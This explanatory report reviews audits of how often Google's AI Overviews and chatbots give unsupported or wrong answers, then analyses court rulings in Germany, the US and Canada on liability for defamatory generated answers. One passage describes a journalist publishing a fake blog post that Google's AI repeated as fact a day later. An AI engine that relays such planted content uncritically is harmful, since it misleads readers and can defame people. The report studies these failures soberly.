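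### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the sources they cite. Each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers collected the searches trending on Google in the United States and ran them from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so earlier searches could not affect the results. Overviews appeared for 7,583 of the 55,393 queries (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for questions, 46.1% for hobbies and leisure, 26.6% for health and 7.5% for politics.

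The researchers used a language model to split each Overview into factual claims, about 13 on average, and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., which the pages only imply |
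| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, according to one page, or 2023, according to another |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
| Not found | 7.0% | A ticket site sells Coachella tickets, but no cited page mentions the site |

Of all the claims, 4.1% were contradicted or had cited pages that disagreed about them. Among the Overviews that the researchers could check, 41.9% had support for every claim, while 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims.

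The software's verdicts seem reliable. Two people rechecked 100 of them, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. But when picking out claims to check, the software missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 Overviews.

The 7.0% is less certain because the software did not read social media or video pages, which supplied about 14% of the cited links and may have contained some of the missing evidence. If such pages supported every contradicted or missing claim in the Overviews that cited them, the combined rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. Only 48% of claims about climate counted as supported, compared with 94.8% for health and 93.7% for politics, mostly because live weather pages had changed by the time the researchers read them.

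The audit measures whether sources support claims, so it cannot show how many claims were false. A forecast that was correct when Google displayed it could count as contradicted a day later, and the claim about Coachella tickets may be true despite failing the audit. Google's advice to eat rocks was wrong but would have passed. The share of claims that are wrong could therefore be higher or lower than 11.0%.

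Older systems seem to have done worse on this measure. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Kevin Wu and colleagues, which found that about 30% of the claims in even a top system's medical answers lacked support. Medical claims may be harder to match with a source than the sports news that dominated the trending queries, so the gap does not show how much the technology has improved.

### Are the cited sites credible?

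An engine that faithfully summarises an unreliable page can still give a wrong answer, so its choice of sources also matters. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. In their study, sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732 for credibility and first-page links averaged 0.611, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings.

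The two teams used different ratings, but this is probably not the main reason their results disagree. Xu and colleagues got the same result when they used factual accuracy ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the organisation that supplied Aral and colleagues' ratings of news sources. In Aral and colleagues' study, those ratings covered only 18.7% of the sites in Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results, and the researchers merged the medium and low categories. The other scores Xu and colleagues used covered 60.4% of Overview links and 48.6% of first-page links, on a scale that can distinguish between sites a broad category would group together.

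Which links count as the first page seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues counted about 32 links per page, and half of them led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which tend to score low. When they compared Overviews with only the top few results, the Overviews' advantage disappeared.

| First-page links included | Average score of Overview sources | Average score of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
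| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

On average, an Overview's sources are slightly less credible than the first search result but more credible than the full page of results. The first comparison is closer to what people do, because they click the top results most.

The searches differed too. Aral and colleagues ran 11,372 queries from existing collections in 2024 and 2025, eventually in 243 countries, and two-thirds were questions. In 2026, Xu and colleagues ran queries that were trending in the United States, and half were about sport. Between the two studies, Google may also have changed how it chooses sources. Applying both methods to the same results pages would show how much each difference matters.

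Aral and colleagues also measured how varied the information was. They turned each sentence of an Overview, and each extract in the ordinary results, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the distance between every pair:

variety = average of (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers, so two sentences with the same meaning score close to 0. Overviews were less varied than ordinary results in every subject, even after the researchers had software rewrite a sample of both in the same style. This fits the worry that a single answer hides alternatives, but sentences written to answer one question will naturally be closer in meaning than extracts from ten pages, some of which may be off the point. A low score could therefore mean that an overview left out a real disagreement, or only that it left out irrelevant material.

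### The New York Times test

At the request of *The New York Times*, Oumi, an AI startup that builds tools for detecting unsupported claims, tested how often Google's AI Overviews are true. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi put 4,326 of the questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer version of its Gemini model. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, gives the results.

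| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers whose links did not fully support them | 37% | 56% |

The newer version was correct more often, but its answers were harder to check. Only 39% of its Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in Xu and colleagues' audit. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. A claim supported three paragraphs below the linked passage would fail Oumi's check but pass Xu and colleagues'. Oumi's method may underestimate how much support Google's model had, but it better reflects what a hurried reader would see after following a link.

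Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". The first objection is weak because, as Oumi points out, Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA result on a corrected version that Google built. The second is stronger. People ask Google many questions that are easier than SimpleQA's and many that have no short answer, so the 91% figure can't be generalized to all Overviews.

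The test could also miss errors. Oumi had another language model mark only the fact that the question asked for, so an Overview with the right year and two false details counted as correct. Oumi checked both of its automated judges by hand, but only on small samples. The example it gives used 25 accurate Overviews.

Searching the web seems to reduce errors. Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests, and the company told the newspaper that Overviews, which search the web, are more accurate than the model alone.

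### Two answers on one page

Researchers can also look for errors by comparing two answers to the same question. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them and a featured snippet for about a third. Both appeared on 322 results pages, and people read each pair to see whether the answers agreed.

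The answers disagreed on about a third of those pages. They gave direct opposites, such as "safe" and "unsafe", on only 1.8% of the pages, or about six. On 18.7% they gave different numbers, for example for how long baby acne lasts. On another 11.8% they differed in some other way, such as how serious a risk was or who it applied to. Comparing only the text that Google had highlighted, which may be all a hurried reader reads, raised the total to 40.7%.

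These conflicts show that parents would often have come away with different advice depending on which box they read. A conflict doesn't mean that either answer is wrong, since two sources may give different but defensible age ranges for the same milestone. The researchers did not have doctors judge the answers, and the result covers only the fifth of queries that produced both boxes.

### Questions about voting

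The day before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NPR reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The story drew on a study of seven systems done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report, 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

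*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers on voting and candidates across 63 closely fought contests. Accuracy depended more on the system than on the question. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The analysis also reports significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

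Two other tests that year gave higher figures. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, also counted incomplete or unclear answers. A Forum AI study, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), counted any answer with at least one factual error.

| Test | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
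|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD | Incomplete, unclear, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| ISD | Potential to mislead meaningfully | 12% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so a broad enough definition of failure can include almost every answer. The questions also differed between studies. ISD picked states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or were fighting over them in court, and an engine is most likely to find an outdated page for those states.

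### How an error gets in

Some errors start in the source. Google's Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. According to The Star, Google linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that did not give the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who opened all three would still not have known which year was right.

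The evidence that social media causes such mistakes is weak. In Oumi's test, Facebook made up 7% of the citations in inaccurate Overviews and 5% in accurate ones. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully an Overview represented them.

A model can misread a good source and give a wrong answer. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him, but said there was no record of his induction. Anyone who opened the link could have found the mistake. ChatGPT has made a related error, attributing material to the wrong publisher. In a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, cited by Aral and colleagues, ChatGPT's search feature was confidently wrong about the source of a quotation in 146 of 200 attempts. That test dates from the feature's launch,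 and the models have changed a great deal since.

An engine can also combine facts about two companies with similar names, as in two disputes that reached the courts, one in Munich and one involving the American firm Wolf River Electric. These errors are hard to check because each detail may be true of one company or the other. Xu and colleagues had to instruct their software to look for facts that an Overview had swapped between two subjects, because a simple search would have found the same words and numbers on the page and missed the swap.

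The user's question can introduce the error. Perplexity described "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist, because it accepted the premise of the query. Engines do not always accept false premises. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert it interviewed would have been "ecstatic" to see students do as well with an ordinary search engine. Hu and colleagues asked Google whether things were safe or unsafe in pregnancy and infancy, and found no evidence that the answers leaned towards the wording of the question.

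An engine can also reject a true premise. In late 2025, a man in Toronto saw a news story about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when he had died. In its Overview, Google answered that there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. The most likely explanation is that the model relied on older pages or its training data, though nobody outside Google can confirm this. ISD classed 6% of answers about voting as out of date. The page behind an outdated answer may have been accurate when it was written, and the text may show no sign of error.

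Finally, someone may publish a page hoping that an engine will repeat it. Thomas Germain, a podcast host at the BBC, wrote a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place, and put himself first in a list of competitors. A day later, Google named him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his invented victory.

Google replied that its ordinary spam protections also cover its AI features, and that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make. That is a reasonable point about Germain's hot dog search, where his trick worked because no other page covered the subject. Most popular searches have plenty of competing pages. But many real searches have few, such as those about a small business or a private person, so a false page about a local plumber might work as easily as Germain's did.

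None of these audits shows how often errors get in by each route. To find out, researchers would have to trace a large sample of false answers to their causes, but outsiders cannot see everything Google gives its model. Oumi had to assume that the model worked from the linked passages, page titles and addresses.

### How an error spreads

A wrong answer could spread in three steps. The engine gives it to many people, some of them copy it onto other pages, and the engine later finds those pages and uses them as sources. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

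People who ask the same question often get different answers. Xu and colleagues ran many queries on more than one day. When both days produced an Overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons. The average overlap between the two sets of links was 0.157 (shared links divided by all distinct links). For two Overviews with eight links each, that means about two links in common. Some of this variation could be due to trending topics, which change from day to day.

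Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, largely ruled out that explanation by sending the same questions about consumer products to Perplexity, ChatGPT's search and Gemini at ten-minute intervals. The engines still cited different sites, although the pages had mostly not changed. Sielinski works for a company that sells measurements of how often engines cite a brand, but the result agrees with Xu and colleagues' figures.

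Answers with different wording and links can still contain the same mistake. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, the tool gave about half of its users a wrong answer about the Toyota 4Runner, usually for the same reason. If 10,000 people asked a question that an engine got wrong 30% of the time, about 3,000 would get a wrong answer. Someone who tried to reproduce the mistake would probably see a correct answer, which makes the problem easy to dismiss.

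There is little direct evidence for the second step. None of these audits followed a false answer from an engine onto other websites. Melumad and Yun's participants passed on what they had read in summaries when they wrote gardening advice for a friend, but the researchers had set that task. Hu and colleagues note that the health site Healthline, which some ratings class as high quality, has published AI-written articles that may contain unreliable medical information. This shows that generated text appears on sites that engines are likely to cite, but not that any of it came from an answer engine.

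The third step is plausible because engines can pick up a new page quickly, as they did with Germain's post, which took a day. About 14% of the links in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied led to platforms where anyone can post, and more than half of the cited sites appeared only once in 40 days, so an obscure page has some chance of becoming a source. Nobody has yet documented an engine citing a copy of its own earlier mistake.

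If this does happen, checking an answer against a second source would be less reliable, because the second page would agree with the answer it came from. A reader would have no easy way to tell.

Xu and colleagues worry about a slower feedback loop. At least half of the pages that Overviews cite carry advertising, and their publishers lose money when people do not click. If publishers then produce fewer good pages, engines may have to rely more on social media, and their answers may become less faithful to their sources. The first part of this argument is reasonable, and experiments have shown that Overviews reduce clicks. The last part is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' own finding that source quality and faithfulness are largely independent. Worse sources would be more likely to make answers less true than to make them less faithful, and the audit did not measure whether answers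 were true.

### How many wrong answers does this add up to?

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. They start from 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of 10%. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

5 trillion × 0.10 ÷ 31.5 million ≈ 16,000

This calculation assumes that every search produces a summary. If only 13.7% of searches do, as in Xu and colleagues' audit, the figure falls to about 2,200. If 42% do, the rate Aral and colleagues found in the United States in 2024, it is about 6,700.

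*The New York Times* made the same assumption when it reported tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports up to 225 billion a year, or about 7,100 a second. An error rate of 9% would produce that many if half of all searches had an Overview.

| Searches with a summary | Wrong summaries per second if 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 15% are wrong |
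|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 1,100 | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| 42% | 3,300 | 6,700 | 10,000 |
| 67% | 5,300 | 10,600 | 15,900 |
| 100% | 7,900 | 15,900 | 23,800 |

The number of searches is the most certain of the three inputs, although "more than 5 trillion" is a minimum. It is a worldwide total, while the rates of 13.7%, 42% and 67% are all from the United States. In 2025, Aral and colleagues found Overviews on 7.4% of searches in Iceland and on none in France or Turkey.

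The share of searches with a summary is harder to estimate. Trending queries are often just the name of a team or a celebrity, so 13.7% is probably too low for search as a whole. Aral and colleagues' queries produced Overviews 67% of the time in 2025, but most of them were questions, which would raise the rate. The best guide may be Agarwal and Sen's click experiment, in which about 41% of participants' own searches produced an Overview. On that basis, a figure near 6,500 a second is more believable than 2,200 or 16,000, if the error rate is right and the rest of the world resembles American desktop users.

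The error rate is the least reliable input. It comes from a set of hard questions with short answers, and nobody knows how often Overviews are wrong on the searches people actually make. The rate would be lower if everyday questions are easier, as they may be, but higher if it counted every false detail in an answer and not just errors in the fact the user asked for.

Even an accurate total of errors would be a poor measure of harm. It would include errors in Overviews that nobody read, and it would count a wrong year for the Marley museum the same as the summary that falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. Schneier and Sanders accept that most of the errors are benign. An error rate for a particular kind of question, limited to mistakes that could change what someone does, would be more informative. The voting study comes closest to this. Its figure of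 5.9% implies that about one answer in 17 could have misled a voter.

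## Is a generated answer the search engine's own statement?

In 2026, courts in Munich and Aachen held Google responsible for generated answers that defamed people and firms, and ordered it to stop showing them. In a trademark case, a Berlin court treated Google's generated answers as summaries of other people's content. American law is less settled, because a 1996 statute protects online services from liability for other people's words, and it is unclear whose words a generated answer contains.

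### The rules for suggestions, links and snippets

The German rules come from two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. The 2013 decision was about autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a query as someone types. A businessman complained that Google completed his name with the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". The court held Google responsible in principle for the suggestions, because its own program had produced them, but required it to act only once it learned of a possible violation.

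The 2018 decision was about ordinary search results. Two people wanted Google to stop linking to forum posts that insulted them. The court held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them and has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages and so can't investigate what they wrote.

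In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. That protection doesn't cover anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

The protection applied even to a misleading snippet in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a snippet that placed the words "indecency with a child" just before the title of a lawsuit he had brought. He had never been charged with such an offence. Both came from a page of Texas court decisions, where an unrelated criminal case preceded his. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because the words came from another site and Google's software had only shortened and formatted them. Google kept its immunity even though it had left the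 snippet up after he complained, whereas in Germany a complaint can create a duty to act.

### The Munich case

The claimants in a Munich case, LG München I (2026), were a publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to the judgment, when someone typed in the name of their online shop, Verlagshaus24, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam".

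On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began by answering yes, the shop was known for dubious business practices. According to the Overview, the shop was linked to two other companies, lured customers into subscriptions, changed its name often and ignored letters. The Overview included advice not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely cautious. Another Overview six days later added an allegation about invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

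Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning did not mention the publishers, who had no connection with either of the companies named.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a similar Overview still appeared. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, Google was showing a different text, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

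On 28 May the court granted most of the requested interim injunction. Google may not repeat the listed statements and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court did not accept that the new text had removed the danger, because the system might generate the old claims again. The injunction does not compensate the publishers for any customers they lost.

### Why the court treated the Overview as own content

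German law distinguishes between someone who causes an unlawful interference directly and someone who only contributes to it. A court can order either to stop, even if they are not at fault. A search engine that helps users find other people's pages is normally a contributor. It becomes directly responsible if it adopts the content of those pages as its own, which courts judge from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user.

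The Munich court found that the Overview was Google's own statement. Google had summarised and evaluated pages in new words, under headings that none of the pages used. The "yes" at the start and the advice at the end also went beyond presenting search results. The court attributed the output to Google because Google had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms.

The court gave most weight to the invented claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or described the supposed name changes.

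But the ruling also covers claims that may have had some support. Google pointed to customer reviews complaining of unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court replied that Google had adopted these complaints, at least insofar as it had built new statements on them. Because the statements could damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough.

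Google also could not rely on the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online intermediaries. Article 6 protects a company that stores content supplied by its users until it knows that the content is illegal. In the court's view, Google did more than store content. The Act lets national courts order a service to end a violation, so Google could have faced some kind of injunction even as an intermediary. Losing the protection probably matters more for damages and for what Google must do before anyone complains.

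The court treated the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly even when it is poorly argued. But this opinion lost its protection because it rested mainly on the false connection with the other companies. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion was produced by an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

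Google won on two points. The publishers had not disproved the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because it found that this claim appeared in neither Overview. That finding is puzzling, because the copy of the first Overview in LG München I ends with almost those words, though they describe "a known scheme" and do not name the publisher as the seller.

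### Why the earlier rulings did not protect Google

Google relied on both decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich court found that the reasons behind the 2018 decision did not apply to an Overview. Links already make the internet usable, so an Overview may be convenient but is not essential. Google can also check an Overview by comparing it with the pages it drew on, without contacting any outside author.

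The 2013 decision on autocomplete was a closer comparison, because autocomplete also produces new text. The court reasoned that a suggestion only helps someone phrase a question, while an Overview answers it.

The court also argued that the older rules would leave the publishers with no one to sue if a false claim took some investigation to disprove. Google would not have to remove such a claim, because those rules would require it to act only on obvious violations. Nor could the publishers sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claim.

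This argument is strong for claims that an Overview invents. It is weaker when the Overview repeats a falsehood from a cited page, because the victim can sue the page's publisher, if the publisher can be found. But the Overview may keep repeating the falsehood after the victim gets the page corrected.

The court left open whether Google must check an Overview only after a complaint. The publishers had complained twice, so the answer would not have changed the result. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that Google is liable as soon as a false Overview appears, although much of the reasoning supports that conclusion. The court clearly rejected limiting Google's duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this rejection may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an Overview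 is.

### "Users can check for themselves"

In paragraph 43 of the judgment, the court considers Google's defence that readers can check an Overview. Google argued that the links show users that the text is based on other people's pages, and therefore that Google is not taking responsibility for it. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can compare the Overview with those pages and know they need to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly.

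The court repeated that the Overview went beyond the linked pages, so the links could not show that its content came from them. The court was willing to assume that users can check and know that they should, but it held that someone who makes a false statement normally remains liable even if further research would disprove it.

The judges took this principle from press law. Because some people read only the front page of a newspaper, German courts let a person sue over a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. They apply the same rule to short teasers on websites and in apps. The Munich court found that an Overview is also complete in itself. Nothing in the Overview indicated that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it.

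The court then reasoned that Google's argument counted against the company. An Overview is useful, in the court's view, because it saves people from opening the pages, and it would lose much of that value if everyone knew it was unreliable and had to check every link.

LG München I cited no research on how people use Overviews, but its view of them fits the evidence that readers rarely open the cited pages. The comparison with a headline is less exact, because a newspaper publishes both the headline and the article, while other people write the pages linked from an Overview. Google could argue that this makes it clearer that the content is not its own. But if a publisher can't rely on its own article to correct a headline, it is hard to see why Google should be able to rely on someone else's page to correct an Overview.

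The finding that the Overview gave no sign of being unreliable is easier to challenge. Google labelled the text as an AI Overview and warns of mistakes on its help page. A later court might decide differently if a clear warning appeared beside the text. But a warning would not rebut the wider principle, and it would do little for a publisher whose customers ignored it.

Checking the source might not even have exposed the error, because the Overviews described the shop as using several names. A reader who opened the law firm's warning and found a different company there could easily have concluded that it was the same business under another name.

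### The Berlin decision

Four days later, a Berlin court described AI Overviews quite differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a company in a perfume group objected to answers about "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known brands. When someone asked for scent twins of one of its perfumes, Google's AI Overview and AI Mode named sellers of imitations and linked to their websites. The company claimed Google was infringing its trademarks and competing unfairly.

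EU trademark law forbids others to "use" a mark in certain ways. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a company uses a mark only if it actively controls the use and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. In 2010, it found that Google did not use a trademark merely by letting advertisers choose it as a keyword.

The Berlin judges applied the same test. They held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI answer as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. Google therefore did not adopt the content and did not need to distance itself from it. They also found that Google had no decisive influence over the answer's content, because that depended on which published information matched the query.

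The unfair competition claim failed because Google does not sell perfume and received nothing for naming the sellers. Google showed paid advertisements above some of the Overviews, but the court treated these as separate from the generated text.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Munich and Berlin decisions conflict. *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that they do not necessarily. It argues that both courts asked whether the text still looked like search results or had become an independent statement, and reached different answers because the texts differed. Grünecker thinks the courts took markedly different views of what a search engine does, and that Berlin's view is closer to how AI search works and to the traditional treatment of intermediaries.

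The results do not conflict, because a company can make its own statement mentioning a trademark without using that mark to promote its goods. The Berlin claimant also did not base its case on false statements, and it told the court that it was not complaining about Google's failure to act after a warning.

The reasoning does conflict on how an average user sees an Overview and on whether Google controls what it contains. SKW Schwarz emphasises that the Berlin answers stayed close to their sources, but the court said its view would hold even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources.

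The table applies each court's reasoning to situations that neither fully decided.

| The Overview | Munich's reasoning | Berlin's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a connection between two firms | Google's own statement | Hard to apply, because no published page contains the claim |
| Restates a false accusation from a cited page | Probably Google's own statement, if it rewrites and evaluates the accusation | Other people's content |
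| Lists sellers, with links | Unclear | Other people's content |

The real disagreement is in the middle row. The Berlin court assumed that the content comes from other people's pages, but the worst claims in the Munich case did not. A court could therefore follow Munich on invented claims and Berlin on faithful summaries, though it would still have to decide how much rewriting turns a summary into a new statement.

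### The appeal, and the rulings since

Google announced in June that it would appeal against the Munich decision, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). *Germany*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, listed the injunction as in force in July. At the end of August, the copy of the judgment in Bavaria's official legal database recorded no appeal, though such entries can be out of date.

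An appeal would go to the higher regional court in Munich and end there, because German law does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in interim injunction proceedings. The same limit on appeals applies to the Berlin case. The Federal Court of Justice could decide the issue only if one of the parties brought a full lawsuit or a different case reached it.

A court in Aachen has followed the Munich court. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account of the case, describes a doctor who until June had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital. When someone searched for his name with the German word for being released from one's duties, Google's AI Mode reported that he had been suspended and convicted of a crime. Those events concerned another former professor.

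The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the answer, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter. On 24 September, less than four weeks after he discovered the answer, the court banned the three versions of the text that he had challenged. It held that Google was responsible for the answers because it provided the AI search, and that Google could easily have checked them. The court found that Google would have learned the claims were false if it had entered the doctor's objections into its own AI.

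Asking an engine to check itself is normally a weak test, but more useful when a complaint has already identified the mistake. The court also had stronger evidence, since the doctor had given a sworn statement and the judges themselves knew that the criminal case involved someone else.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability. He cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's invented claim and a Hamm ruling that imposed a similar duty under unfair competition law. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may then give its first guidance on the question. That guidance might not settle defamation cases, which rest on different rules.

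Vetrugno's list also makes the agreement look firmer than it is, because he leaves out the Berlin decision. He includes a Frankfurt court that accepted liability for a false Overview in principle, but PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* points out that the court dismissed the claim because the Overview was not false.

### American cases

In the United States, Section 230 may protect the company completely. If it doesn't, the claimant must still prove defamation, which is harder than in Germany. A private person generally has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It isn't obvious whose knowledge counts when a machine writes the sentence, although a complaint to the company can make its staff aware that the statement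 is false.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) was decided entirely on the second obstacle, because OpenAI did not rely on Section 230. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl had access to the real complaint, soon found that the answer was false, and did not publish it.

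On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes and he did not believe the answer. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no loss for which he could recover damages. Each finding was enough to defeat the claim.

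The Georgia court accepted a defence based on checking and the Munich court rejected one, but the facts differed. In Georgia, Riehl checked the answer, so it did Walters no harm. In Munich, Google argued only that its users could check. A court could consistently hold that a claim fails when the only reader disbelieved the answer but succeeds when many readers probably believed it. The two courts do disagree about warnings. The Georgia court treated warnings about mistakes as part of the evidence that the answer was not a statement of fact, whereas the Munich court held that users' awareness of AI's mistakes did not excuse Google.

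Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to have been harmed. It sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. He had sued other solar companies. According to Wolf River, customers cancelled contracts after reading the statement. If it can prove that, Google can't argue, as OpenAI did, that nobody believed the answer. The two sides first disputed whether a state or a federal court should hear the case, and by late 2025 neither court had ruled on whether Google was liable.

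In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI models generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes, and cited invented sources for them. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not identified anyone who was misled, but on 24 July 2026 the court allowed it to proceed. Starbuck still has to prove his allegations, and after *Walters* the question of who read and believed the answers is likely to be central.

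*Bouck v. Meta* (2026) raises the question of whether Section 230 still covers a platform when its own AI tools generate part of an advertisement. A platform has a better argument for immunity than an answer engine does, because an advertiser chooses the product, pays for the advertisement and can usually approve the wording, whereas no outsider approves an AI Overview. If a platform is partly responsible for creating an advertisement that its tools helped to write, it is hard to see how Google could avoid being partly responsible for creating an Overview. A ruling for the platform would be less helpful to Google, because a court could base it on the advertiser's role.

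### The Canadian case

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google in Ontario over an AI Overview that falsely identified him as a sex offender. A First Nation cancelled his December 2025 concert after someone read the Overview, and later apologised to him. The Overview had apparently confused him with another man with the same surname. The case has not yet gone to trial.

Canadian law is more favourable to MacIsaac than American law would be. Canada has no statute with the broad immunity of Section 230. A claimant in Ontario has to show that the words refer to them, would lower their reputation, and were read by someone else. The court then presumes that the words are false and caused damage, and the defendant has to prove a defence. MacIsaac can point to readers who believed the Overview and acted on it.

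Google's best argument may be that it did not publish the statement in the legal sense. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that linking to a defamatory page does not by itself publish what the page contains. But that case concerned a bare link, which only tells people where to find something. This Overview contained the accusation itself, so readers did not have to follow a link to see it.

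### Should answer engines have immunity?

The argument for immunity starts from *O'Kroley*. Search engines have always selected and shortened other people's text, and courts have protected them even when the result was misleading. An Overview arguably does the same with better software. If search engines lost their protection for rewording a page, they would have an incentive to copy sentences out of context instead, which could be less accurate.

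There is also a practical argument against making Google liable for every mistake. It can't have people review its answers before showing them, and the cited pages do support most of the claims in them. If every mistake could lead to a lawsuit, the cheapest response would be to avoid saying anything unfavourable about anyone. Readers who asked about a dishonest builder might then get no warning, even though there were true warnings on the web. Grünecker raises a similar concern about overly restrictive moderation. Section 230 also lets a company end many cases early, which matters because a company that has to pay for years of litigation may remove true statements even if it would eventually win.

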